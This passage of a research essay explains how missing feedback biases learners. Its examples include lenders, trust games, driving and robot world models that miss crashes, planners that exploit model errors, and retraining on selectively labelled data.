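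It can also be rational for an agent to stop learning about an action it has rejected. Each extra try may do harm, and if a good alternative exists, a more accurate estimate may not be worth the risk. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, make this point about social groups. They simulated an agent that repeatedly chose a helper from one of four groups. Members of every group helped 90 percent of the time, but the agent at first expected 50 percent from each. It used Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best. Over 40 rounds it settled mostly on one group, and its estimates for the others stayed too low. Agents that chose groups at random estimated them more accurately.

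The agent lost nothing by its choice, because the groups were equally helpful. But its beliefs about the neglected groups were still wrong. Denrell's result does not rule this out, because the prior was too pessimistic about every group. A similar error could persist in a software agent that starts with a pessimistic prior about unfamiliar commands and already has a command that works.

Denrell and March found that learning more slowly, less precisely or with a worse memory reduces the bias, because a bad first result has less influence. But such a learner is also more likely to persist with options that really are bad.

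### The lender that never finds out

Avoidance becomes permanent if an agent acts only when its estimate is above a threshold. Jiang and colleagues study this with a "greedy" lender, which fits a model to its past loans and lends to everyone whose predicted value is above a threshold.

Their theorem concerns a group that is only just worth lending to. It makes up a tenth of applicants and shares no relevant features with the rest, so loans to other people carry no information about it. Suppose the bank has made 100 loans to the group, the value of individual loans has a standard deviation of 1, and the group's true average is 0.1 above the cutoff. The bank's estimate of that average then has a standard error of 0.1, so it has about a 16 percent chance of falling below the cutoff. If it does, the bank refuses the whole group from then on and receives no data that could correct the estimate.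 The expected loss grows in proportion to the number of applicants.

If the group were slightly below the cutoff and the bank overestimated it, the bank would keep lending and would see its mistake in the new repayment data. For a software agent, the refused group could be a type of command that it judges slightly too risky to run and that has little in common with the commands it does run.

The trap is less likely to last if the agent sometimes runs out of better options. Komiyama and Noda's *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) models a job market where unprejudiced firms share all their hiring data and always hire the candidate with the highest predicted skill. The candidates come from equally skilled groups, but the firms must learn separately how to interpret each group's qualifications. Each firm sees a fixed number of candidates from each group.

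Early data may, by chance, lead firms to underestimate a minority group. They then hire almost no one from that group, so they don't discover their mistake. When the groups are the same size, the total loss from bad hires grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of firms, so the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero. When the groups differ in size, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of firms, apart from slowly changing factors. An underestimated candidate has to look better than every rival to be hired, which is harder when most of the rivals come from the other group. By the same logic, an agent with a dozen workable tools is less likely to return to one it has underestimated than an agent with two.

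Jiang and colleagues also measured the losses from greedy learning on ten public data sets, on topics such as credit, income and customer cancellations. The data included every outcome, so the researchers could hide the outcomes of the cases a model rejected. They trained an initial model on 5 percent of each data set and used it to decide on the rest. The loss from each wrong acceptance or refusal was the case's distance from the cutoff. They compared the greedy model with an adaptive one that leans toward accepting a case when its prediction is uncertain.

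The table shows total losses for four of the data sets, with the cutoff set so that half of the cases fall below it. The two pairs of columns are for linear and logistic regression.

| Data set | Linear, greedy | Linear, adaptive | Logistic, greedy | Logistic, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer cancellations | 46.98 | 14.89 | 61.04 | 34.89 |
| Bank marketing | 164.23 | 74.64 | 23.22 | 23.23 |
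| German credit | 14.70 | 9.63 | 35.71 | 20.33 |
| Adult income | 239.45 | 144.92 | 43.48 | 42.63 |

With two cutoffs per data set, the adaptive model had a lower loss than the greedy model in all 20 comparisons that used linear regression and in 17 of the 20 that used logistic regression. In the other three, the losses were equal or nearly equal. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the adaptive model, because the researchers chose its best setting after seeing the results, while the greedy model had no setting to choose.

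Adding a small bonus that shrank over time to every prediction also cut the loss on customer cancellations from 46.98 to 18.83 with linear regression. A bonus can only turn refusals into acceptances, so much of the greedy model's loss there must have come from refusing cases it should have accepted.

### Evidence from people

People who decide whether to trust a stranger face the same one-sided feedback. They learn of their mistake if they trust someone who cheats them, but not if they refuse to trust someone honest. In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested whether this explains mistrust. According to Dean's summary, *The Trust Gap*, each of 120 participants received €7.50 and watched 56 short videos of other people. For each person, they decided whether to hand over the money in the hope of getting back half of a €30 pot.

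Participants thought 52 percent of the people in the videos would share the money, but 80 percent actually would. Some participants learned a person's decision only if they had trusted that person. Others learned it every time, and their estimate rose to 71 percent.

A third group received no feedback. Participants with full feedback were less cynical than both this group and the group with one-sided feedback. The experiment therefore shows that missing feedback can sustain mistrust. It doesn't show that missing feedback created the mistrust, since participants were already too pessimistic when they arrived.

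Fetchenhauer and colleagues, in *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, also mention that people may underestimate others as a precaution against serious mistakes. That might explain the initial pessimism, but it fits less well with the rise to 71 percent, because a fixed safety margin should not shrink when people get more information. The remaining gap of nine percentage points is compatible with both explanations.

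People also trust more than their own beliefs justify. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe two earlier studies in *Trust versus Rationality* in which participants could keep $5 or pass it to a partner, who would receive $20 and could return $10. Participants put the chance of getting money back at 45 percent in one study and 59 percent in the other, while 79 and 90 percent of partners returned it. Based on these expectations and the odds participants demanded in a comparable gamble, only 30 percent should have handed over the money, but 64 and 56 percent did. Dunning and colleagues argue that many of them felt refusing would be insulting. A social norm can therefore lead people to collect evidence they would have missed if they had acted on their own estimates.

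Evidence on risk-taking is harder to interpret. Dittmar and Duchin (2016) found that executives who had lived through a bankruptcy or another financial shock at an earlier employer later took on less debt and invested less. The hot stove effect predicts this, but these executives may also have learned something true about debt or become more afraid of it.

Laboratory experiments can separate these explanations by showing some participants the results of the option they did not choose. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* did this in a task where an option became better or worse over time. In the second period, participants who saw only the results of their own choices chose the better option 44 percent of the time when the changing option had improved and 67 percent when it had deteriorated. For participants who saw both results, the figures were 52 and 64 percent,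 even though they should have noticed an improvement as easily as a decline. Full information roughly halved the gap, from 23 to 12 percentage points, so missing feedback cannot be the only reason people are slow to return to an option that has improved.

### Evidence from language models

Bai and colleagues reproduced their simulated result in two online experiments with 2,404 people, who formed different opinions of equally helpful groups. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a task from the psychology literature in which language models assigned work to members of invented demographic groups that did not differ in ability. The models sorted the groups into different jobs more sharply than human participants did, and the effect was stronger in newer and larger models. Most attempts to prevent this sorting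 had little effect, but an explicit reward for exploration reliably reduced it.

Language-model agents that keep written notes may also overreact to a single failure. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested 11 models on 256 invented tasks, each with a choice of two tools. One tool had worked in 80 to 93 percent of past runs and the other in 50 to 70 percent. A model read the record of a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, then wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model chose a tool after receiving the lesson, the full log of past successes and failures, and the result of the last run.

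The models chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time with the lesson in memory, compared with 0.4 percent with an irrelevant note. Lessons from a lucky success of the worse tool had no comparable effect. The models varied widely, and only six of the 11 clearly showed the effect in a separate, exploratory analysis.

Whether the shift is an error depends partly on the information in the log. When the log didn't include a statement that failures were independent of each other, a recent failure could reasonably suggest that the tool had broken. The effect was about four times as large in that case, but it remained even when the log included the statement.

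The experiment measured a single choice, and the models never ran the tools. An agent that acted on such a lesson would stop collecting results for the better tool, so its log would contain less and less evidence against the lesson. Changing the instructions for writing lessons helped. When the models received the same neutral instruction after both successes and failures, and could say that nothing needed to change, they chose the worse tool after a chance failure only 3.1 percent of the time.

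## When does missing experience make an agent too confident?

An agent that underestimates a danger usually discovers its mistake, but not if someone else prevents the harm each time. The agent then keeps taking the risk, and its record of safe outcomes keeps growing.

### How averted crashes become safe endings

Suppose a log records 1,000 times that a car approached a pedestrian at the edge of the road. In 990 cases, the pedestrian was about to step out, and the driver braked. In the other ten, the driver saw the pedestrian stop and wait, and kept going. None of the 1,000 cases led to a collision, so such approaches look safe.

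Recording the braking could help mark the approach as dangerous, but a model that simply predicts outcomes from actions learns that braking ended safely all 990 times and that keeping going ended safely all ten times. The log has no example of the crashes that keeping going would have caused on the other 990 occasions. Unconfoundedness fails here because the drivers kept going only when they could see that it was safe.

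A model can also fit such a log while ignoring the action altogether. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove this for data that contain only one action per situation. Let f(x, a) be any predictor of the outcome of action a in situation x, and let π(x) be the action on record for x. The predictor

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

makes the same prediction as f for every recorded case, so it fits the data equally well, but it takes no account of the action. The proof does not show that training will produce such a predictor. In practice, though, one published robot model came close to it. It gave an average score of 0.603 to commands that completed a task and 0.601 to altered versions that failed.

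In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a set of tests for robot world models, the instructions described a failed attempt to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a video of a successful lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to training data in which most attempts succeeded.

An agent can also misjudge risk when its logs do contain crashes. Drivers brake hard mainly when they are already in danger, so hard braking and collisions often appear together. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, point out that a collision predictor trained on such data may rate braking as more dangerous than driving on. During training, they penalized their predictor whenever adding braking to a path raised its predicted risk.

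### Crashes that the world models left out

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested two published models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam recordings of real collisions from an accident collection called MM-AU. In each recording, the car with the camera was part of the crash. The researchers started the predictions about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model received one camera frame and the path the car went on to take, but no information about how other road users would move. It then generated a single 25-frame video.

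When started half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9 percent of the scenes and GEM in 12 percent. The researchers' own model, which they call a neutral world model, did so in 86 percent. They trained it on a roughly even mix of routine driving and MM-AU videos, with crash clips making up 41 percent of the training samples. They also gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 5 to 16 percent for Vista and from 78 to 92 percent for the neutral model.

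The researchers also recorded why each missing collision did not happen. With both Vista and GEM, the most common reason was that the camera car left its intended path, for example by slowing down or stopping. In other videos, the gap between the vehicles stopped closing because they moved at the same speed or the scene froze. These two reasons together account for nearly two thirds of the scenes for each model. In the remaining videos without a collision, the other road user changed course or speed, or vanished. For example, a van that hit the car in reality disappeared from Vista's video.

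A model that predicted crashes everywhere would also do well on this test, so the researchers tried all three models on uneventful driving. On 50 uneventful MM-AU clips, the neutral model generated a false collision in 8 percent, compared with 2 percent for Vista and GEM. That 8 percent is only four clips, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 percent. On 100 clips from a routine driving collection, no model exceeded 1 percent. The neutral model's videos of routine driving were about as realistic as the others' or better, so measures of realism would not have revealed the large difference found on the accident footage.

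To test whether better predictions lead to better choices, the researchers used 200 scenes from the NAVSIM driving benchmark. In each scene, two driving programs had proposed different paths, one scoring above 0.9 out of 1 on the benchmark and the other below 0.2. A fixed formula scored each world model's videos of the two paths. Paths chosen using Vista averaged 0.637 on the benchmark, and those chosen using the neutral model averaged 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have averaged 0.959. These averages imply that Vista found the better path in roughly 58 to 66 percent of scenes and the neutral model in 77 to 82 percent, compared with 50 percent for random choice.

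The last test used a research van and a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. In six trials, a person drove the van slowly while someone pulled the dummy across its path. The researchers took five frames from before each crossing and five during it, and used each model to choose between driving on and braking. The table shows how often each model's choice matched the driver's.

| Stage | Driver's choice | Vista | Neutral model |
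|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | Drive on | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| During the crossing | Brake | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The neutral model made three errors, each time braking too early, in the last frame before the dummy began to cross. In one frame during a crossing, Vista's videos scored 0.75 for driving on and 0.59 for braking, while the neutral model's scored 0.06 and 0.98. The 60 frames come from six trials on one route, so they are weaker evidence than 60 separate encounters. The test also ran afterwards on recordings, because the neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate one video.

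### Is survivorship the cause?

The study clearly shows that two leading models miss imminent crashes and that a neutral model, trained partly on crashes, misses far fewer. It is less clear that the absence of crashes from the training data caused the difference, because the neutral model was also trained on a different kind of footage and with a different method. The crash scenes in the test came from the same collection as much of that footage, so the neutral model may have done better partly because the scenes resembled its training footage.

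The uneventful MM-AU clips rule out one version of this objection, that the model generates a crash whenever it sees footage of this kind. The study didn't test how well a model trained only on uneventful MM-AU clips would predict crashes. The planning tests are more helpful, because the neutral model had not trained on NAVSIM or on footage from the van.

Another problem is that the researchers took the path they gave the models from the full recording, so it continues past the impact and may include a sudden stop or swerve that the crash caused. A model trained on crash clips could learn to recognize a crash from the path alone. The uneventful clips can't test for this, because their paths contain no impact. None of the paths in the planning tests came from a crash, so those tests can check for it, and the neutral model still did better on them.

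The departures from the path also have two possible explanations. When a model slows the car down, it shows the result of a different action instead of predicting what driving on would lead to. It may have learned to do this because cars in its training data nearly always slow down for obstacles. It may also just be bad at following unusual or imprecise paths, and the researchers had to estimate the MM-AU paths from video. Comparing how closely the models follow similarly shaped paths in uneventful scenes could help to tell these explanations apart, but the study reports no such comparison. Either way, a planner that uses the model gives the dangerous path the score of a cautious one, much like crediting a blocked action with the outcome of the action that replaced it.

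People judged by eye whether each video showed a collision. The labelling program hid the models' names and shuffled the videos, which protects against favouritism, but the study gives no figure for how often different people would agree. That omission matters less for the planning tests, where software scored the videos.

Rarity and selection are the hardest causes to separate. Crashes are a tiny share of all driving, and a model that has seen too few to learn what they look like would fail in the same way as one misled by averted crashes. In principle, more data of the same kind would fix only the first problem. Crashes would slowly accumulate, but drivers would still avert the same share of them. Adding accident videos changes both the number of crashes and the share of dangerous encounters that end in one, so the improvement does not show which change mattered.

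Accident videos may even introduce the opposite bias, because the dangerous encounters in them usually end badly. The uneventful test clips come from before the trouble began, so the study doesn't show how often the neutral model would predict a crash in a near miss. The model did rate braking above driving on in all 30 crossing frames, so it doesn't treat every action in a dangerous situation as equally bad.

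Xu and colleagues ran a closer comparison with a robot arm, keeping the robot, the task and the starting model the same. They took recordings of the arm picking up and placing a cup, altered the commands so that, for instance, it let go too early, and ran the altered commands on the real arm. They trained one copy of the model on 31 successful recordings. They trained another for the same number of steps on those 31, plus 90 failures and 24 altered runs that still succeeded.

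In two rounds of tests on new commands that failed, the copy trained only on successes made predictions closer to success in 27 of 30 cases, compared with 10 of 30 for the copy that had also seen failures. Adding only the 24 altered successes left the first-round count at 15 of 15, so the failures seem to have made the difference, rather than the extra or unusual footage. Three outside raters, who did not know which model had made each video, judged that 0 of 15 predictions showed success for the model trained with failures, compared with 8 of 15 for an earlier version trained only on successes.

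Learning from failures can make a model less optimistic without making it better at recognizing danger. In simulation, the researchers compared 140 failures from a robot's ordinary attempts with 140 failures produced by altering copies of successful runs. The ordinary failures lowered the model's scores for successful and failing actions alike, leaving a gap of only 0.014 between them. With the altered copies, the gap was 0.124. Each altered copy began the same way as a successful run, which may have helped the model learn what the action changes, although the two sets also differed in the types of failure. On a separate set of tasks, the model rated only 2.5 percent of failing actions as successes, but it also rated 99 percent of successful actions as failures.

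### Searching for the best-looking plan

A planner makes optimistic errors worse because it picks the plan with the best predicted outcome. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans, each with a true harm rate of 5 percent. Its world model's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 2.5 percent, so the agent picks that plan and expects half the real risk. With 10 plans the lowest estimate would be about 3.5 percent, and with 1,000 about 1.8 percent.

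This effect is called the optimizer's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) puts the overestimate at roughly σ√(2 log N) for N equally good plans whose errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. This formula gives a slightly high result for values of N as small as these.

Qu and colleagues prove a more general version. Let J(a) be the model's score for plan a, J\*(a) its true value and e(a) = J(a) − J\*(a) the error. The planner picks the plan â with the highest score, while a\* is the plan that is really best. Since J(â) is at least as high as J(a\*), it follows that

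J\*(a\*) − J\*(â) ≤ e(â) − e(a\*).

The left side is what the planner loses by choosing â instead of a\*. If the model is right on average about every plan, e(a\*) averages zero, so on average the planner overestimates its chosen plan by at least as much as it loses. The bound depends only on the errors for these two plans, so a model can be accurate for almost every plan and still lead to a terrible choice.

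With survivorship bias, we can't even assume that the model is right on average about each plan. Suppose one in every 100 possible plans is very dangerous, but the model rates it above all the others because its data include only the safe endings of such plans. The planner will choose a dangerous plan whenever it finds one, so a more thorough search makes a dangerous choice more likely. The chance is about 10 percent with 10 random plans, 63 percent with 100, and almost 100 percent with 1,000.

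Experiments partly support this. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies planners that score plans with a model learned from human preferences. Searching harder lowered the true result on every task but one. Standard checks did not detect this, because they use existing data rather than the plans the planner considers. On a drawer task, one scoring model was 88 percent accurate on held-out data, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true value.

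*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner it tested overestimated the reward of its own plans by about 2 points. It found no evidence that adding a precise, gradient-based search to random sampling exploited the model's errors more than sampling alone. Much of the overestimate came from a scoring method that was optimistic by design, so the planners may have had similar errors wherever they searched.

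A better model may not fully solve the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to reality. The paper proves that, if policies may change over time, any model that doesn't rank all policies exactly as reality does is exploitable, except in trivial cases where all policies have the same value. The proof doesn't show that the mistake is large or that a planner will find it.

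An agent can also inherit the error without running a planner. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that some agents train on experience generated by a world model but don't use the model once deployed. These agents can still keep the model's biases.

### Does the model's own uncertainty give warning?

One possible safeguard is to avoid plans whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. A common way to measure this uncertainty is to train several copies of a model from different random starting points and check how much their predictions differ.

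Measures of this general kind can work in unfamiliar situations. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 427 hours of video of simulated robot tasks and games. They tested three measures of how unstable its predictions were, and all three tracked its errors on about 9,000 new sequences. The errors were concentrated in situations rare in the training data.

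But a dangerous situation can be common in a log of survivors. The pedestrian example has 1,000 recordings of the approach, all of which end safely. Copies of a model trained on those recordings will all predict that the next approach will end safely too. The copies have different starting points but learn from the same data, so their agreement is not evidence about the missing outcomes. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such methods, also finds that copies with a shared bias can show little disagreement where they are wrong.

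In *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, Howe (2026) used a simulation to separate the effect of selection from that of scarce data. Whether a case entered the training data depended partly on a hidden factor, and Howe varied the correlation between that factor and the outcome. Five copies of a model produced ranges that should have contained 90 percent of outcomes. When the correlation was 0.9, the ranges contained only 64.4 percent in the regions where cases were least likely to enter the data. When there was no correlation, the ranges were about right even though data in those regions were still sparse, so the false confidence came from selection.

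Weighting the cases by their exact chance of entering the data reduced the share of outcomes inside the ranges to 43.1 percent. Howe raised it back to 88.9 percent by also modelling how cases were selected. This method needs a variable that affects whether a case enters the data but not how it turns out, such as whether a reviewer happens to be offline. Without one, it reached only 40.3 percent.

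Uncertainty can be a poor guide to danger even when the log contains harm. Wang (2026) tested this in *Learning from World Feedback* with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in a ten-metre square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot measured distances with a simulated laser scanner and did not know how the obstacles would move. At each step, a planner used a world model trained on 200 earlier runs to compare 50 action sequences. It chose the one with the lowest score, which was the remaining distance to the goal plus a weighted risk penalty.

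Without a risk penalty, the robot collided in 26 percent of 200 runs. The table shows the collision rates for four kinds of penalty, tested with the same model, planner and starting positions.

| Risk penalty based on | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | 16% | 14% |
| Time until the robot gets too close to an obstacle | 12% | 11% |
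| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 4% | 1% |

The increase from 26 to 34 percent is 16 more collisions, and Wang does not report testing whether it could be due to chance. There was no sign that the penalty helped, but there were clear signs that the other three did.

A penalty on uncertainty pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow passages, because the model's uncertainty was often low close to obstacles and higher in open areas, where there was little to hit. Across about 50,000 situations, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles. Near moving ones it was −0.06, because the model could predict their movement well once the robot had seen them.

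Wang limits this finding to tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and a small difference in action can decide whether harm occurs. Uncertainty penalties work better when the agent sees everything and the amount of harm changes smoothly.

The experiment also differs from learning only from survivors because the collision predictor trained on about 50,000 recorded steps that included collisions. An agent whose guard had prevented every crash could not have trained this predictor. The distance penalty needs no record of crashes, but its designer must know in advance that being close to an obstacle is dangerous.

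## Does retraining on new experience correct the error or entrench it?

An agent that keeps learning acts on its risk estimates, and its actions produce the log from which it learns the next ones. This feedback loop has four steps:

1. The agent estimates the risk of an action.
2. It uses the estimate to decide whether to propose the action.
3. The log gains an outcome only if the action runs.
4. The agent learns a new estimate from the log.

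The loop corrects an error if the outcomes from step 3 are inconsistent with the estimate. Suppose an agent proposes a command only when it estimates that the command's harm rate is below 5 percent, and retrains on the newest outcomes after every 1,000 chances to use the command. As in the earlier example of a thousand actions, the guard in the table blocks 90 percent of harmful proposals and 5 percent of harmless ones.

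| True harm rate | Old estimate | Guard | New outcomes in the log | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | No | 1,000 runs, 100 harms | 10% |
| 10% | 2% | Yes | 865 runs, 10 harms | 1.16% |
| 2% | 4% | No | 1,000 runs, 20 harms | 2% |
| 2% | 10% | No | None | 10% |

Without a guard, the agent that underestimates the danger learns of its error, but 100 harms occur in the process. With the guard, its estimate falls once, from 2 to 1.16 percent, and then stays there, because the guard filters every later log in the same way. The agent that estimates a 2 percent risk at 10 percent never runs the command, so it has nothing to learn from. An agent that estimates the same risk at 4 percent still runs the command, so its overestimate does no lasting damage.

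An estimate can also swing back and forth. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of predictions that influence what they predict, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give the example of hospitals that follow up on patients with a high predicted risk of readmission. If the follow-up works, the prediction prevents the readmission. Suppose 30 percent of a group of patients return without a follow-up and 10 percent with one, and the hospital follows up whenever its estimate exceeds 20 percent. It starts with an estimate of 30 percent, follows up and sees 10 percent return. After retraining on that result, it stops the follow-ups and sees 30 percent return, then retrains and starts them again. Recording who received a follow-up would end the cycle, since the hospital could then estimate the two rates separately.

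### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

In game theory, false beliefs can survive because nobody tests them. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes a situation in which every player acts optimally given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what would happen after other actions. Players can repeat such a game forever without seeing anything that contradicts their beliefs. Nash equilibrium, the more familiar concept, is stricter because it requires each player's choice to be the best response to what the others would actually do, even in situations that never arise.

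Suppose an agent can either ask its user before restarting a server, which is worth 1, or restart it at once, which is worth 2 if the user approves and −5 if the user objects. The user would always approve, but the agent puts the chance at 50 percent, so it expects −1.5 from restarting at once and asks every time. It would restart at once only if it put the chance above 6/7, or about 86 percent. Because it always asks, its experience confirms that asking is worth 1 but contains no evidence about restarting at once.

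An overconfident agent can be in the same position. If it believes a mass deletion is harmless and a guard blocks every attempt, the agent can correctly predict each block and still be wrong about the deletion.

Fudenberg and Levine (2008) contrast the false beliefs that persist in a self-confirming equilibrium with those behind a mistaken change of policy. A policy maker who misjudges how people will respond may adopt a bad policy, but the results then show the error. The operator who removes a guard because the log looks safe makes this kind of mistake, and discovers it over the next thousand actions. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the false belief keeps players from taking the action that would refute it, so they can correct it only if they experiment enough with actions they consider inferior.

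False beliefs about untaken actions may not matter if everyone behaves as they would with true ones. Levine and Fudenberg proposed conditions for this, under which a self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, disproved their theorem with a counterexample and proved an alternative with a different condition. Even in the simple restart example, a false belief makes the agent give up half the value it could have had every time.

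### Retraining on accepted cases

Equilibrium theory identifies errors that can last, but not whether retraining leads to them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study that question in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, for a model that is used to decide which cases to accept when outcomes are known only for accepted cases. Performative prediction is the study of models whose use changes the population they make predictions about, as when a bank's lending decisions change people's credit scores.

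Let θ stand for a model's adjustable numbers, and let J(φ, θ) be the average prediction error, or loss, of model θ on the population that results from using model φ. Repeated risk minimisation means using the current model θₜ, collecting data and choosing the next one by

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises J(θₜ, θ).

A model is stable if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining converges to a stable model when εβ/γ is below 1, where ε measures how strongly the model changes the population, β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the training signal, and γ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. After each round, at most this fraction of the distance to the stable model remains, so a ratio of 0.5 means the distance at least halves.

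The proof assumes that the data include every outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues use a two-point example to show how badly retraining can fail when some outcomes are missing, even if the model has no effect on the population.

In lending terms, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have the feature x = −1, and one in ten has x = 1. The model has a single parameter θ between 0 and some maximum B, and it predicts repayment with probability

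σ(θx) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx)).

The bank lends when this probability is at least one half. If it saw every applicant's outcome, it would minimise

0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^(−θ)).

The slope of this expression is σ(θ) − 0.1, which is positive for every allowed θ, so the best choice is 0. But a bank that starts with any θ above 0 lends only to applicants with x = 1. The loss on their loans is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so a single round of retraining moves θ to B, the opposite end of the range from the full-data answer, and it stays there.

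If B is 3, the model gives the accepted applicants a 95 percent chance of repaying and the rejected ones a 5 percent chance. Its average loss is 0.05 on the loans the bank made, but 2.75 over all applicants. The full-data model has an average loss of 0.69. So a bank that checked its model against its own loans would think the model had improved greatly.

The example is extreme partly because the model is crude. Its one parameter can raise the prediction for one group only by lowering it for the other. A model with a separate estimate for each group would not swing to the limit, but it would still have no outcomes for the group it refused. The lender that wrongly rejects a group of good borrowers has the same problem, since it never finds out that they would have repaid.

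### Preparing for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy uses the rejected applicants' features, which the bank does have. Suppose the bank knows only that a rejected applicant's chance of repaying, α, lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Let ℓ₀ be the model's loss if the applicant defaults and Δ the amount by which the loss differs if the applicant repays. The expected loss is ℓ₀ + αΔ, a straight line in α, so it is highest at one of the two limits. The method replaces that maximum with a slightly higher curve that standard training methods can handle more easily:

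ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)).

Training then uses the real loss for accepted applicants and this worst-case loss for rejected ones.

In the two-point example, if the bank knows nothing about rejected applicants (l = 0 and u = 1), the method puts the minimum at θ = 0.105 instead of 3. The predicted chances of repayment are then 53 percent for the accepted group and 47 percent for the rejected one. These are close to the full-data answer of 50 percent for everyone, but even a small error can keep the bank from observing any of the missing outcomes. Here, 47 percent is below the bank's cutoff, so it still refuses nine applicants in ten.

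The paper proves a limit on the error. Let O be 1 for accepted cases and 0 for rejected ones, and let R be the largest size of an applicant's feature vector. For logistic regression, a standard model of yes-or-no outcomes, one round of robust retraining differs from one round with full data by at most

(R / γ) × the average of (1 − O)(u − l).

The bound shrinks when the bank rejects fewer people or knows more about those it rejects. If κ is the largest such difference for any starting model, the distance from the stable full-data model eventually falls to at most κ / (1 − εβ/γ), or arbitrarily close to it. The proof does not show that robust retraining converges, so the model may keep moving within this distance. The bound can be very loose. In the two-point example with B = 3, it allows a difference of about 20, though the whole range is 3 and the actual difference is 0.105.

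The method narrows the limits by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. A constant L is the most the chance can change per unit of distance between applicants. If L is 0.15 and a rejected applicant is at distance 2 from an accepted group that repays 80 percent of the time, the applicant's chance must be at least 50 percent. Each new kind of accepted applicant can narrow the limits further.

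Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated loan market based on real credit-score data. In each of 400 rounds, a bank saw 100,000 applicants and retrained a logistic regression model. After each round, credit scores rose for applicants who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the rest, by an amount that depended on the model's prediction. The training also penalised differences between the scores the model gave Black and white applicants.

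The robust method matched the loss of a model trained on every outcome and ended closer to that model than any other method did. Training only on accepted applicants did worse, and adding accepted applicants from earlier rounds hardly helped. A method that weights cases by their chance of acceptance became unstable, as one might expect when a fixed cutoff gives some applicants no chance. Chang and Wiens's method ended further from the full-data model but had a similar loss when feedback was stronger, so distance between models is an imperfect measure of how much an error matters.

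The main experiment gave the bank the correct value of L, but a bank with a fixed cutoff can't learn L from accepted applicants alone, because two populations can look identical above the cutoff and differ below it. Estimating L from 2,000 applicants accepted at random gave 0.287 instead of the correct 0.15. Using this estimate increased the distance to the full-data model from 0.212 to 0.363 but raised the loss by only 0.001. Robust retraining therefore still needs information from outside the loop, such as expert knowledge or some random acceptances.

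### When a little evidence is enough

A feedback loop can be strong and still correct itself. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform where a video's watch time depends partly on its quality and partly on the platform's own prediction, because the platform promotes videos it expects people to watch. Suppose quality has a weight of 10 percent and the prediction 90 percent. After retraining,

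new prediction = 0.1 × quality + 0.9 × old prediction.

The error shrinks by a tenth each round, so less than a tenth of it remains after 22 rounds. If the prediction's influence is so strong that errors would grow, a penalty on large predictions can still make retraining converge to a scaled version of quality. That is good enough for ranking videos, but a risk estimate on the wrong scale could put an action on the wrong side of a cutoff.

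The proof holds even if the model changes how often each kind of case appears in the data, as long as no kind disappears. A guard that always blocks a certain command violates this condition, and so does an agent that never proposes it. The remaining influence of the truth then falls from 10 percent to zero, and the estimate stops improving.

The same arithmetic applies if the agent fills the gaps in its log with its own predictions. Hardt analyses language models that train on a mixture of real text and text from earlier models. With only model-written text, the ideal retrained model is the same as the old one, but including a fixed share of real text shrinks the error by that share each round.

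Suppose operators measure the true outcome for 5 percent of blocked commands of one kind, and the agent's predictions fill in the rest. If the agent trains only on the newest batch, its error halves in about 14 rounds. If it keeps every old batch, old guesses increasingly outweigh the new measurements, and halving the error takes about a million rounds.

An agent can avoid much of this problem by marking which outcomes are its own guesses. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that can't tell its guesses from true outcomes. In each round it receives either the true label of a case or the label that one of its earlier versions would have given. If it knew which labels were its own, it could ignore them and learn normally.

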